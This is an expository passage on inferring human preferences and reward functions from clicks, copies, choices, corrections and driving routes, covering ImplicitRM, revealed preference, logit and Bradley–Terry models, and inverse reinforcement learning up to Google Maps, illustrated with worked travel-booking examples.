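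Inverse propensity weighting avoids the difficulty because its estimate uses only clicks. The rule *Click > Skip Above* partly avoids it, since people have usually seen the results above the one they click. But every preference this rule produces contradicts the displayed order, and Joachims and colleagues note that programs trained on such preferences tend to reverse the ranking.

With chatbots the problem takes another form, because users usually see the answer but have no particular reason to react to it. A traveller may copy a good itinerary into an email, yet she will rarely copy a pleasant exchange about whether Lisbon is hot in May. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for training reward models on such data. They model a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no variables:

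copy = (the user likes the answer) × (the user is disposed to act).

Every answer then belongs to one of four groups: liked and active, disliked and active, liked and passive, disliked and passive. A copied answer must belong to the first. An uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three, and ImplicitRM divides it among them by probability. Let y be the estimated chance that the user likes the answer and t the chance that she is disposed to act. The chance that she liked an answer she did not copy is

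y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

Suppose y is 0.6 for both the itinerary and the chat about Lisbon, while t is 0.5 for the itinerary and 0.05 for the chat. If the user copies neither, the estimate falls to 0.43 for the itinerary but only to 0.59 for the chat. The program uses these probabilities as training labels, so the uncopied itinerary counts as 43% liked and 57% disliked. It trains one network to predict y and another to predict t, then computes new labels from their predictions and repeats the cycle.

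Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. They also assume that, for a given prompt and answer, liking and acting are independent, and that every copy expresses approval. The group probabilities are hard to get right because copies alone reveal only the product yt. A copy rate of 0.3 fits y = 0.6 and t = 0.5 or y = 0.5 and t = 0.6 equally well. In web search, swaps can separate the two factors because moving a result changes whether people see it but not the result itself. ImplicitRM's two networks, by contrast, both take the same prompt and answer as input, and the proof does not show that training will separate the factors correctly.

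The results are still good on the team's own tests. The team took three datasets with explicit ratings, hid most of the information to imitate implicit feedback, and measured how well each method recovered the original labels. The table gives R², the share of variation in the labels that a model's predictions account for.

| Dataset | Missing copies treated as dislikes | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
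|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer assuming that users dislike the answers they don't react to, an assumption the rival methods in the third column also drop. ImplicitRM's lead over the best of them is small, and on two of the three datasets a rival had a lower average error. ImplicitRM improved most on the naive approach where reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, its R² was higher by about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers drew a reaction, and by about 0.10 when 90% did. The team also used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, one chatbot gave safe answers 84% of the time when trained with the naive reward model and 93% with ImplicitRM, as judged by a language model.

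These experiments simulated users' copying. The simulation set the chance of a reaction from each answer's true label, regardless of whether it was the sort of text people copy, so it did not reproduce the contrast between factual answers and casual chat that motivates the method. A trial on real logs that also asked a sample of users whether they liked the answers they did not copy would provide much stronger evidence.

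### What departures from a recommendation reveal

Many systems go beyond ranking and recommend a single option. The main evidence is then whether the user takes it, and a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. Suppose the travel assistant has narrowed a traveller's e to between €0 and €40, and uses the midpoint, €20, as its estimate. An early flight is €25 cheaper than an otherwise identical later one, so the assistant recommends the early flight. If the traveller books it, her e is below €25, and the range shrinks from €40 wide to €25. If she pays extra for the later flight, her e is above €25, and the range shrinks to €15. Because the assistant recommends whatever is best at the midpoint, following the recommendation always leaves a wider range than departing from it.

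In *Deviation-Based Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2021) prove a version of this for the more realistic case where the system also has information that users lack. Their example is a navigation app that detects traffic jams, used by local drivers who know which roads are dangerous. If the app recommends an empty road and a driver refuses to take it, the app can infer that something is wrong with the road, without waiting for an accident. In their model, the app's range of uncertainty always shrinks by more than half when a driver departs from a recommendation, and never by that much when the driver follows it.

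Following the app's advice is even less informative than in the flight example, because drivers reasonably assume that the app has seen a jam. Once its advice is fairly good, they stop overriding it for small reasons, and learning almost stops while the app is still making mistakes. When the range had narrowed to 15% of its original width, 10,000 simulated trials produced no further learning.

Komiyama and Noda propose that the app withhold its recommendation when two routes look about equally good, and tell the driver so. The travel assistant would similarly offer both flights without recommending either when the early one is about €20 cheaper. Whichever she books, the range roughly halves, and a wrong choice does her little harm. After 10,000 simulated users, this policy had lost about a hundredth as much value to poor choices as one that always recommended something.

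The size of that gain depends on the model, which assumes two options, rational users who understand how the app chooses its messages, and a single unknown quantity that every driver knows. An app can learn about the same road from thousands of drivers, but it can learn a traveller's e only from her own bookings, which are rare. Users must also be experts on the matter in question. A traveller knows how much she hates early starts, but if she rejected the recommended flight because she wrongly believed it had sold out, her choice reveals little about e.

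### Signs of an uncorrected system

The simplest test is to change the order of the list. With the 06:00 flight first, it got 240 clicks and the 10:00 flight got 120. If the two flights swap places, the model predicts 320 clicks for the 10:00 flight and 90 for the 06:00 flight. In both orders the flight listed first gets more clicks, so a service that reranks by raw counts will keep whichever order it started with.

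A second sign is that more data stops helping. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, five times as many clicks improved the weighted learner but not the unweighted one, because more data reduces random error and leaves position bias unchanged. A flat learning curve can have other causes, such as a model too simple for the task, so it doesn't prove position bias, but it is a reason to run the swap test.

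Designers should also be suspicious if new models get worse as the live system gets better. Hager and colleagues reproduced this pattern with two-tower models in simulation. A good ranker keeps good items at the top, and if it never moves them, the effect of their quality on clicks cannot be separated from the effect of their position. Even if items move enough, a model that misdescribes how users click can misestimate the items' quality if its errors vary with placement. When the model described users correctly, the quality of the old ranking introduced no bias.

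A high acceptance rate alone does not show that a system has learned its users' preferences. Komiyama and Noda advise against using the share of users who follow recommendations as a measure of performance, since people may follow a system that ignores part of what they know and want. If travellers accept 95% of an assistant's suggestions, the assistant may have learned their preferences, or it may have stopped learning about them.

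## Estimating preferences from single choices

The first estimate of what the traveller's time is worth assumed that nine times in ten she books the flight she prefers. There was no evidence for that figure, and it was the same for close decisions and obvious ones. To improve the estimate, a designer needs a rule that connects preferences to choices. Economists started with a strict rule, under which people never choose an option they like less than another available one.

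### Revealed preference

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference to economics in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have had another for the same money or less, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second.

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the exact definitions. Basket x is *revealed preferred* to basket y if a shopper bought x when y cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if y cost less. In the strict case she could have bought y and spent the change on more of something, so she must like x better than y. Her purchases satisfy the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) if they contain no cycle in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

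Two purchases are enough to break the axiom. Suppose the traveller spends €100 a month on taxi rides and airport lounge visits.

| Month | Price of a ride | Price of a visit | What she buys | Its cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | €10 | €20 | 2 rides, 4 visits | €100 | €80 |
| May | €20 | €10 | 4 rides, 2 visits | €100 | €80 |

In both March and May, the shopper could have bought the other month's basket for €80. Her March purchase therefore implies that she strictly prefers the March basket, and her May purchase implies the opposite. No fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

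Anyone who maximises a utility function (what AI researchers call a reward function) satisfies GARP, provided that more of everything is better. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. Without the condition that more is better, every set of purchases would be consistent with maximising a utility function, because someone indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything.

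Afriat's theorem also supplies a test. Purchases satisfy GARP exactly when one can find a utility level u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for each, such that every pair of purchases s and t satisfies

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices).

Here λ(t) is roughly what an extra euro was worth to the shopper at the time. A computer can search for these numbers quickly using linear programming. For the traveller, the two conditions are u(May) ≤ u(March) − 20λ(March) and u(March) ≤ u(May) − 20λ(May). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20 × (λ(March) + λ(May)), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

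A designer can learn only a limited amount from this test. Two purchases can be inconsistent only if the shopper could have afforded each basket when she bought the other. Someone who books three flights a year on three different routes will hardly ever be in that position, so she would pass with almost any pattern of bookings. A failure is also hard to interpret, because it can result from a single slip or from complete confusion. Afriat later proposed measuring how serious a failure is by shrinking every budget by the same factor until the cycle disappears. In the taxi example the factor is 0.8, so the traveller behaved as if she wasted up to a fifth of her money.

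Flights raise a further difficulty because they are sold only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a consistent shopper can violate GARP if every good she can buy comes only in whole units. The problem disappears if she can also buy a divisible good, even one the observer never sees. A traveller who chooses a cheaper flight and spends the savings on other things probably meets that condition.

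### The exponential choice model

People also choose differently from identical lists. If a traveller takes the later flight on most Mondays and the early one on the rest, at the same fares, then the only strict explanation is that she is exactly indifferent. Her four-to-one split would tell the designer nothing. A probabilistic model makes use of it:

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / (the sum of exp(β·u(b)) over every option b, including a).

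The parameter β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest utility. Suppose three flights have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, she picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 3, she picks the best one 95% of the time. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her chance of picking the best flight approaches 100%.

McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) traces the model to psychology, where L. L. Thurstone suggested in 1927 that people's valuations vary at random from one occasion to the next and that they pick whichever option looks best at that moment. In 1959 Duncan Luce instead started from an axiom about odds and derived a rule in which the probability of choosing each option is proportional to a positive number, which the exponential formula writes as exp(β·u). McFadden connected the two models. If the random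 parts of the valuations are independent and follow the same distribution, Luce's rule holds exactly when that distribution is a particular skewed bell curve, which McFadden called Weibull and later writers call Gumbel. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which gives similar answers for two options but is much harder to compute for many.

McFadden also noted that a single traveller whose tastes vary at random produces the same choice frequencies as a population whose members each have fixed but different tastes. Pooled bookings therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, which matters for personalisation.

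With only two options, the formula simplifies to

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(a) − u(b)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Developers of language models commonly use it to turn annotators' choices between pairs of answers into a reward function. They set β to 1 and train a neural network to give each answer a reward r, making the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model. If the network gives two answers rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts that annotators will prefer the first 73% of the time. The training penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, when an annotator picks the first answer, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, when an annotator picks the second. In the second case, training moves the two rewards closer together. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't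 change it.

### What the model assumes

The model gives each option a single utility, so a person's majority choices can never form a cycle in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the shortcuts people use to decide can produce such cycles. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 1* describes a person who ignores small differences on one attribute and decides by another. Suppose flights leave at 07:00, 07:40 and 08:20, and each costs €10 more than the one before. A traveller who thinks forty minutes is too little to matter decides by price, so she takes the 07:00 over the 07:40, and the 07:40 over the 08:20. But she thinks eighty more minutes of sleep is worth €20, so she takes the 08:20 over the 07:00.

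Utilities also have to stay the same from one choice to the next. In an example from the Indiana slides, a person ranks three options as 1-2-3 on one occasion, 2-3-1 on another and 3-1-2 on a third. Each ranking is consistent, but when an analyst pools the occasions, option 1 beats option 2 two times in three, 2 beats 3 two times in three, and 3 beats 1 two times in three. No set of fixed utilities would fit the pooled data. A traveller who flies alone in one month, with children in the next and to a funeral in the third could produce data like this.

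The usual fitting method multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded choices, which is correct only if one choice does not influence the next. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that annotators' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, although reward modelling treats the labels as independent.

The formula also assumes that the same β applies to every choice and every person. The name "rationality parameter" can mislead, because a low β doesn't necessarily mean that anyone chose badly. Hess and Train (2017) describe people as differing in how strongly factors outside the model affect their choices. If a traveller collects loyalty points and the designer left points out of the formula, her choices look erratic even when she has calculated them carefully. Other explanations for erratic choices don't fit the formula at all. *A tutorial on learning from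 preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists two: options too close in value for the person to tell apart, and several conflicting utilities in one person.

The denominator of the formula contains every option the person chose from, so the designer must also know what those were.

Luce's axiom, *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, has attracted the most criticism of the model's assumptions. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. The formula satisfies this because the ratio P(a)/P(b) is exp(β × (u(a) − u(b))), which doesn't involve any third option.

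Airlines often sell seats on the same plane under two flight numbers, and this is enough to violate the axiom. Suppose travellers split evenly between an early flight and a later one. The assistant then adds a second listing for the early flight, at the same fare, under a partner airline's number. All three listings have the same utility, so the model predicts a third of bookings for each, and the early flight's total share rises from 50% to 67%. But travellers who prefer the later flight have no new reason to switch, so it should keep half the bookings, and the two early listings should get a quarter each.

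McFadden makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour, and credits the economist Gérard Debreu with the objection. He adds that changing the noise distribution isn't enough, because any model based only on each option's average utility, without regard to which options resemble each other, has the same problem. One remedy is to let the random parts of similar options' utilities be correlated, so that a traveller who dislikes one early listing today dislikes both. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, built such a model and called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". A travel service can avoid the crudest cases by merging duplicate listings before fitting a model.

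The axiom is still used because it leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten flights, and a model that allowed any mixture of those rankings would need a probability for each. The exponential model needs only nine numbers, the utility gaps between one flight and each of the others. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a Stanford textbook, names differences between people as a key limitation of the axiom. Even if annotators only compare two answers at a time, a developer who uses their verdicts to predict choices from a longer list still relies on the axiom.

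### Putting a price on a later departure

Suppose one American route has an early flight and a later one that are otherwise alike. Travellers take the later flight 80 times in 100 when it costs $60 more, and 50 times in 100 when it costs $100 more. Give the later departure a utility of k and each dollar of fare a utility of −w. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

ln(P(later) / P(early)) = β × (k − w × extra fare).

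With β set to 1, the two observations give two equations:

k − 60w = ln(80/20) = 1.386
k − 100w = ln(50/50) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 40w = 1.386, so w is about 0.0347 per dollar and k is about 3.47. Dividing k by w gives e = $100, the amount that travellers would pay to avoid an early start.

Neither observation would have been enough alone. The even split at $100 gives the dollar value of the later departure but doesn't determine w. The 80% share at $60 is consistent with a later departure worth $74 if w is 0.1, or $199 if w is 0.01. The assistant therefore needs to observe choices at different fares, and the fares should vary for reasons unrelated to travellers' wishes. If the airline charges more on days when people especially want to sleep in, the fall from 80% to 50% understates how much the fare matters.

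Setting β to 1 was arbitrary. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that we can estimate only the product of the scale β and each weight from choices. Doubling β halves the estimates of both k and w and leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

| β | Utility of a dollar (w) | Utility of the later departure (k) | Dollar value (k/w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0347 | 3.47 | $100 |
| 2 | 0.0173 | 1.73 | $100 |
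| 0.0347 | 1 | 100 | $100 |

The last row measures utility in dollars, which makes the weights easy to read. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, part of the documentation for choice-modelling software, recommends this in some cases. When utility is in dollars, the analyst has to estimate the scale from the data.

Comparing raw utilities between groups can be very misleading. Suppose business travellers choose the later flight 67 times in 100 when it costs $60 more and 50 times in 100 when it costs $100 more. With β again set to 1, the later departure has a utility of 1.77 for them, about half the figure for the first group, even though both groups value it at $100. The business travellers may book in more of a hurry, or care about something the formula omits.

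If the later flight costs $140 more, k − 140w = −1.386, so the model predicts that 20% of travellers will take it. This forecast is the first real test of the model, because its two unknowns can always be set to fit two observations exactly. With 100 choices at each fare, chance alone gives the forecast a 95% range of roughly 9% to 39%. The break-even point is accurate to about $11 either way, and estimating it is less risky than extrapolating beyond the observed fares.

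McFadden made a much larger forecast of this kind in the 1970s, before San Francisco's BART rail system opened. As he recalls in ACCESS Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. His team surveyed commuters, fitted choice models to their existing trips and predicted 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a model's individual weights are right, and a travel assistant would need those weights for its reward function.

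The $100 can also be interpreted in two ways. If each traveller wavers around the same value, the figure describes everyone. If travellers have fixed tastes that differ, the same data and forecast imply that a fifth of them would pay less than $60 for the later flight and another fifth would pay more than $140. An assistant that assumed $100 for each of them would then often book the wrong flight. It could instead use the population's spread as its starting belief about a new customer and revise that belief using her bookings.

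The choice model also changes how strong the evidence from each booking is. Suppose the traveller chooses between flight A, with its night in the transfer airport, and flight C, and the price weight is 0.0347 per euro. If her time is worth €1 an hour, A is better by €4, but she still books C 47% of the time. If it is worth €10 an hour, C is better by €140, and she books it 99% of the time. She is therefore 2.1 times as likely to book C in the second case, compared with nine times under the nine-in-ten assumption. One booking of C raises the probability that her time is worth €10 an hour from 0.5 to 0.68, rather than to the 0.9 calculated earlier.

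### Corrections and demonstrations as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that the exponential formula can handle many kinds of behaviour besides picking from a list, if the designer works out which options the person was implicitly choosing from. They wrote about robots. Someone who shows a robot how to cross a room has chosen one path out of all those she could have shown. Someone who pushes its arm aside has chosen one push out of all possible pushes, and someone who switches it off has chosen that over leaving it running.

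A reward function scores what the robot does, and a push isn't something the robot does. Each option therefore needs a translation into robot behaviour, which Jeon and colleagues call its *grounding*. A push stands for the robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new position. Switching off stands for the path so far, followed by standing still. The formula then applies to the translated options:

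P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for).

In the travel assistant example, flight A costs €90 and takes 19 hours, while B and C each cost €110 and take 3 hours, with B leaving at 06:00. The table shows what we could infer from each action about e and h (the value of an hour) if the traveller made no mistakes.

| Action | Options she chose from | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
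| Comparison: asked about A and C, she picks C | A and C | h is above €1.25 |
| Demonstration: she books C herself | A, B and C | h is above €1.25, and e is above zero |
| Correction: she moves a direct booking from 06:00 to 10:00 | The departure times of the direct flights | e is above zero |
| Switching off: she stops the assistant as it is about to buy A | Stopping it, or letting it buy A | A is worse than no flight |

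These are the inequalities of revealed preference again, and the formula reduces to them as β goes to infinity. With a finite β, each action changes the probabilities of reward functions without ruling any out. A designer can combine several kinds of action by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind, provided the actions are independent given the reward.

The approach can also correct the overly literal reading that a thumbs down means a bad result. Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a choice of what the person expected over what the robot did, because they cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. For example, a traveller who expected the usual three-hour flight may give a thumbs down to a five-hour flight, even though it was the best on sale.

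In the simulated environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were the most informative feedback to ask for at first, when the robot knew little about the reward. Comparisons became more useful later, for fine adjustments. However, their formalism does not determine which options the person was choosing from, so the designer has to guess them. For example, a person who pushes a robot is not shown the set of all possible pushes. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward, and that a robot with a wrong model of people may end up with a worse reward function than one a designer could write by hand.

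Jeon and colleagues treat even a hand-written reward function as a choice from all the reward functions the designer might have written. The designer presumably chose it because it led to good behaviour in the cases they had in mind. On that reading, "find the cheapest flight" is evidence that the cheapest flight was acceptable on the routes the designer pictured, but it is little evidence about a route where the cheapest flight includes a night in an airport.

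## Estimating a reward function from sequences of actions

Many actions matter mostly for what they lead to, but the exponential choice model gives each option a utility as if the choice settled the outcome. Suppose flight C costs €110 on Monday, and the traveller looks at it and closes the app without booking. She expects Friday's fare to be either €80 or €120, with equal chances. A program that treats this as a choice between a flight and no flight would infer that the trip is worth less than €110 to her. But she may plan to buy on Friday at either price, paying €100 on average. In that case it makes sense for her to wait even if the trip is worth €500 to her.

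Research on single choices often deliberately leaves out this problem. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested their method partly on a flight-booking task. They made each choice independent to avoid long-term planning and *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier action produced a later result.

### The problem Ng and Russell posed

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as "Monday, fare €110, no ticket". An *action* leads to a new state, which sometimes depends on chance, as when waiting leads to one of two fares. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states make up a *Markov decision process*.

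The value of an action, usually written Q, is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. If the trip is worth €500, buying on Monday has a Q of 500 − 110 = 390, and waiting has a Q of 500 − 100 = 400. Many models also multiply each later reward by a discount factor slightly below 1, once for every step of delay.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of estimating a reward function from behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy that earns the most under a given reward function. Engineers had studied a version of the problem, called inverse optimal control, since the 1960s. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed it for Markov decision processes, where the task is to find the reward function a person is maximising, given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities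 and her optimal behaviour.

Their starting point is a condition that Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in a few lines. If rewards depend only on states, the observed action a₁ is optimal in state s exactly when, for every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where the sums run over the possible next states s′ and V is the value of each under the observed policy. For the traveller who waits, the average value of Friday's two states must be at least the value of holding a €110 ticket now. These are inequalities like those of revealed preference, with future consequences included. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, so Ng and Russell added a tie-break that favours rewards under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by a wide margin.

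"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" presents three algorithms. Two need the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arose. The third works from a sample of observed sequences, which is all a user log contains.

### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can perform as well as a person without finding her true reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes, tolls and turns. A policy's value is then

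value = w · μ,

where w lists the weights and μ lists the average total of each feature when someone follows the policy. Suppose a commuter's trips average 22.5 minutes and €1 in tolls. If a program's trips have the same averages, they earn the same average reward as hers, however much she minds a minute or a euro.

The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. Once the largest margin falls below a small number ε, the algorithm can choose at random among the listed policies, with suitable probabilities, and come within ε of the person's reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds and demonstrations. In a simulated grid world, their method also needed far fewer demonstrations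 than programs that copied the expert's actions.

They then tried it in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. When the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstration was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. When the driver was careful, both figures were close to zero.

The learned weights are less reliable than the driving they produce. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, so collisions should have had a weight of zero. The algorithm gave them a small positive weight, which means the learned reward function slightly favours collisions. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. This is a serious limitation for completing a specification, because the theory's guarantee about driving covers only the roads and traffic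 of the demonstrations, and a designer wants weights that also work elsewhere.

### Probabilities for reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept every candidate reward function and gave each a probability. They start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule, using a likelihood that allows for mistakes:

P(action a in state s | R) ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a)).

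This is the exponential choice model with Q in place of utility and α in place of the rationality parameter β. Q is calculated as if the person acts optimally after the current step.

Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that having a ticket settled before Friday is worth nothing extra to the traveller and that it is worth €40 to her. In the first case waiting is better by €10, and in the second buying now is better by €30. With the price weight estimated earlier, α = 0.0347 per euro, she would wait 59% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second. If she waits, the assistant's probability that an early ticket is worth nothing extra to her rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

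Ramachandran and Amir proved that if a program must act on its present beliefs, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward function under those beliefs. The average is hard to compute because each candidate reward function requires solving a new planning problem. Their sampler moves through the candidates in small steps and reuses the last optimal policy, since a small change in reward usually leaves that policy nearly unchanged. In tests on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method. However, these tests used simulated agents with known kinds of imperfection, not people.

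The likelihood also requires that the person is pursuing reward, not exploring, and that her policy doesn't change over time. A new customer who opens five flights to learn how the app works violates both assumptions.

### Maximum entropy over whole routes

Abbeel and Ng's method has trouble with people who vary. If three-quarters of drivers take one route and a quarter take another, no single best route has the right average features, and many different mixtures of policies might. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity by choosing the probability distribution over routes that matches the observed averages and is otherwise as evenly spread as possible. The measure of spread is entropy, −Σ P ln P. Maximising it with the average features held fixed makes ln P equal to a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so

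P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ).

Here f lists the route's features, θ lists their weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all routes.

To find θ, the program makes the observed routes as probable as possible. Their average log-probability is

L(θ) = θ · f̄ − ln Z(θ),

where f̄ is the observed average of the features. The derivative of ln Z(θ) is Σ f(route) × P(route), which is the average that the model expects. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is therefore

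observed average features − expected average features.

Suppose drivers can choose between a 20-minute route and a 30-minute route, and 75% take the faster one. Travel time is the only feature. The observed average is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 30 = 22.5 minutes. With a time weight of zero, the model predicts an even split and an average of 25 minutes. The gradient is the observed average minus the predicted one, which is −2.5. The program multiplies the gradient by a step size of 0.04 and adds the result to the weight.

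| Updates so far | Time weight | Predicted share on the faster route | Expected minutes | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25.00 | −2.50 |
| 1 | −0.100 | 73.1% | 22.69 | −0.19 |
| 2 | −0.108 | 74.6% | 22.54 | −0.04 |
| Limit | −0.110 | 75% | 22.50 | 0 |

The step size matters because, with a step size of 0.4, the first update would take the weight to −1, where the model predicts that almost nobody takes the slower route, and the second would take it back nearly to zero.

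For two routes, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same weight directly, as −ln(75/25)/10. The method becomes useful when there are too many routes to list. A street grid ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, but only 121 intersections. Ziebart and colleagues therefore work with intersections and road segments. A backward pass from the destination sums the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip from each point, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the origin uses those probabilities to compute how often drivers would be expected to use each segment. Multiplying these frequencies by the segments' features gives the expected averages used in the gradient.

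Bayesian IRL assigns probabilities one turn at a time, so it can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first road. The driver has two equally good turns at the first junction, so Bayesian IRL gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. These probabilities can change on the return trip, where the routes branch in a different order. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

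Ziebart and colleagues count this as an advantage, but whether it is one depends on how different the routes are. If the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of one block they pass, drivers may think of them as a single route, and a 50% probability for the alternative is about right. The maximum-entropy model then makes the same error as the choice model did with one flight sold under two flight numbers.

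They tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The program trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
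|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Largest-margin weights | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice (as in Bayesian IRL) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Largest-margin weights closed less than half of the gap between predicting the fastest route and using maximum entropy, while the turn-by-turn model closed most of it. The weights may not suit someone driving to work, because they describe taxi drivers, who may follow a passenger's instructions or consider their next fare.

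### IRL on the world's roads

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to Google Maps. Their paper, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, describes what they believed was the largest published use of IRL in a real setting. They used two weeks of trips by people navigating with the app, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. The average car trip lasted 13 minutes and crossed about 100 road segments. The road network had 200 million states.

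Several shortcuts made the computation possible. The team divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward function for each. They merged road segments that offered drivers no choice of exit and split up the most complicated junctions, which made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy. They also devised an algorithm that considers all the ways of continuing a trip for a fixed number of steps, then assumes that the driver takes the single best route from there. With no steps it reduces to a margin method like Abbeel and Ng's, with one step to Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited steps to maximum entropy. Using ten steps gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy. Training the final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over a large cluster.

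Maximum entropy had another problem on real roads because they contain loops. A driver could circle a block any number of times, so there are infinitely many routes. If the penalty for each extra segment is too small, the number of routes grows with length faster than each route's probability shrinks, and the sums in the backward pass grow without limit. Starting with a time weight of zero, as in the two-route example, would therefore fail on a real map. Barnes and colleagues instead started with Google's existing penalties.

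The main measure was the share of trips in which the highest-reward route exactly matched the driver's route. For cars worldwide, it rose from 42.8% with the existing hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was about 24%. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) presents both gains as global, but its two-wheeler results come from nine test cities.

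The results from those cities show where the improvement came from. All the learned models in the table used the team's new algorithm.

| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-set penalties | Not reported | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Small neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
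| A separate weight for every road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus segment weights | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

With the largest reward function, the new algorithm beat the next-best IRL method by only about 0.2 percentage points. Adding the segment weights made a much bigger difference. These weights can capture facts about a road that no feature in the database describes, and written specifications leave the same kind of gap. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it had a gate, and the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road, so the program learned a large positive reward for that segment.

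The Nottingham correction improved the directions by compensating for the map's errors about which roads were passable. Drivers had wanted a short, passable route all along, so we learn nothing new about their preferences from the correction. A reward function that compensates for map errors can give good directions while misdescribing what drivers want. The segment weights also don't help on new roads or in cities with no trips in the data.

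The match rate measures how well the program predicts routes, but drivers may take a route for reasons other than liking it. The app was already giving directions on these trips, so some drivers were probably following its earlier advice. The team also removed unusually long trips as poor data, and some of these may have been trips where people took the scenic road on purpose.

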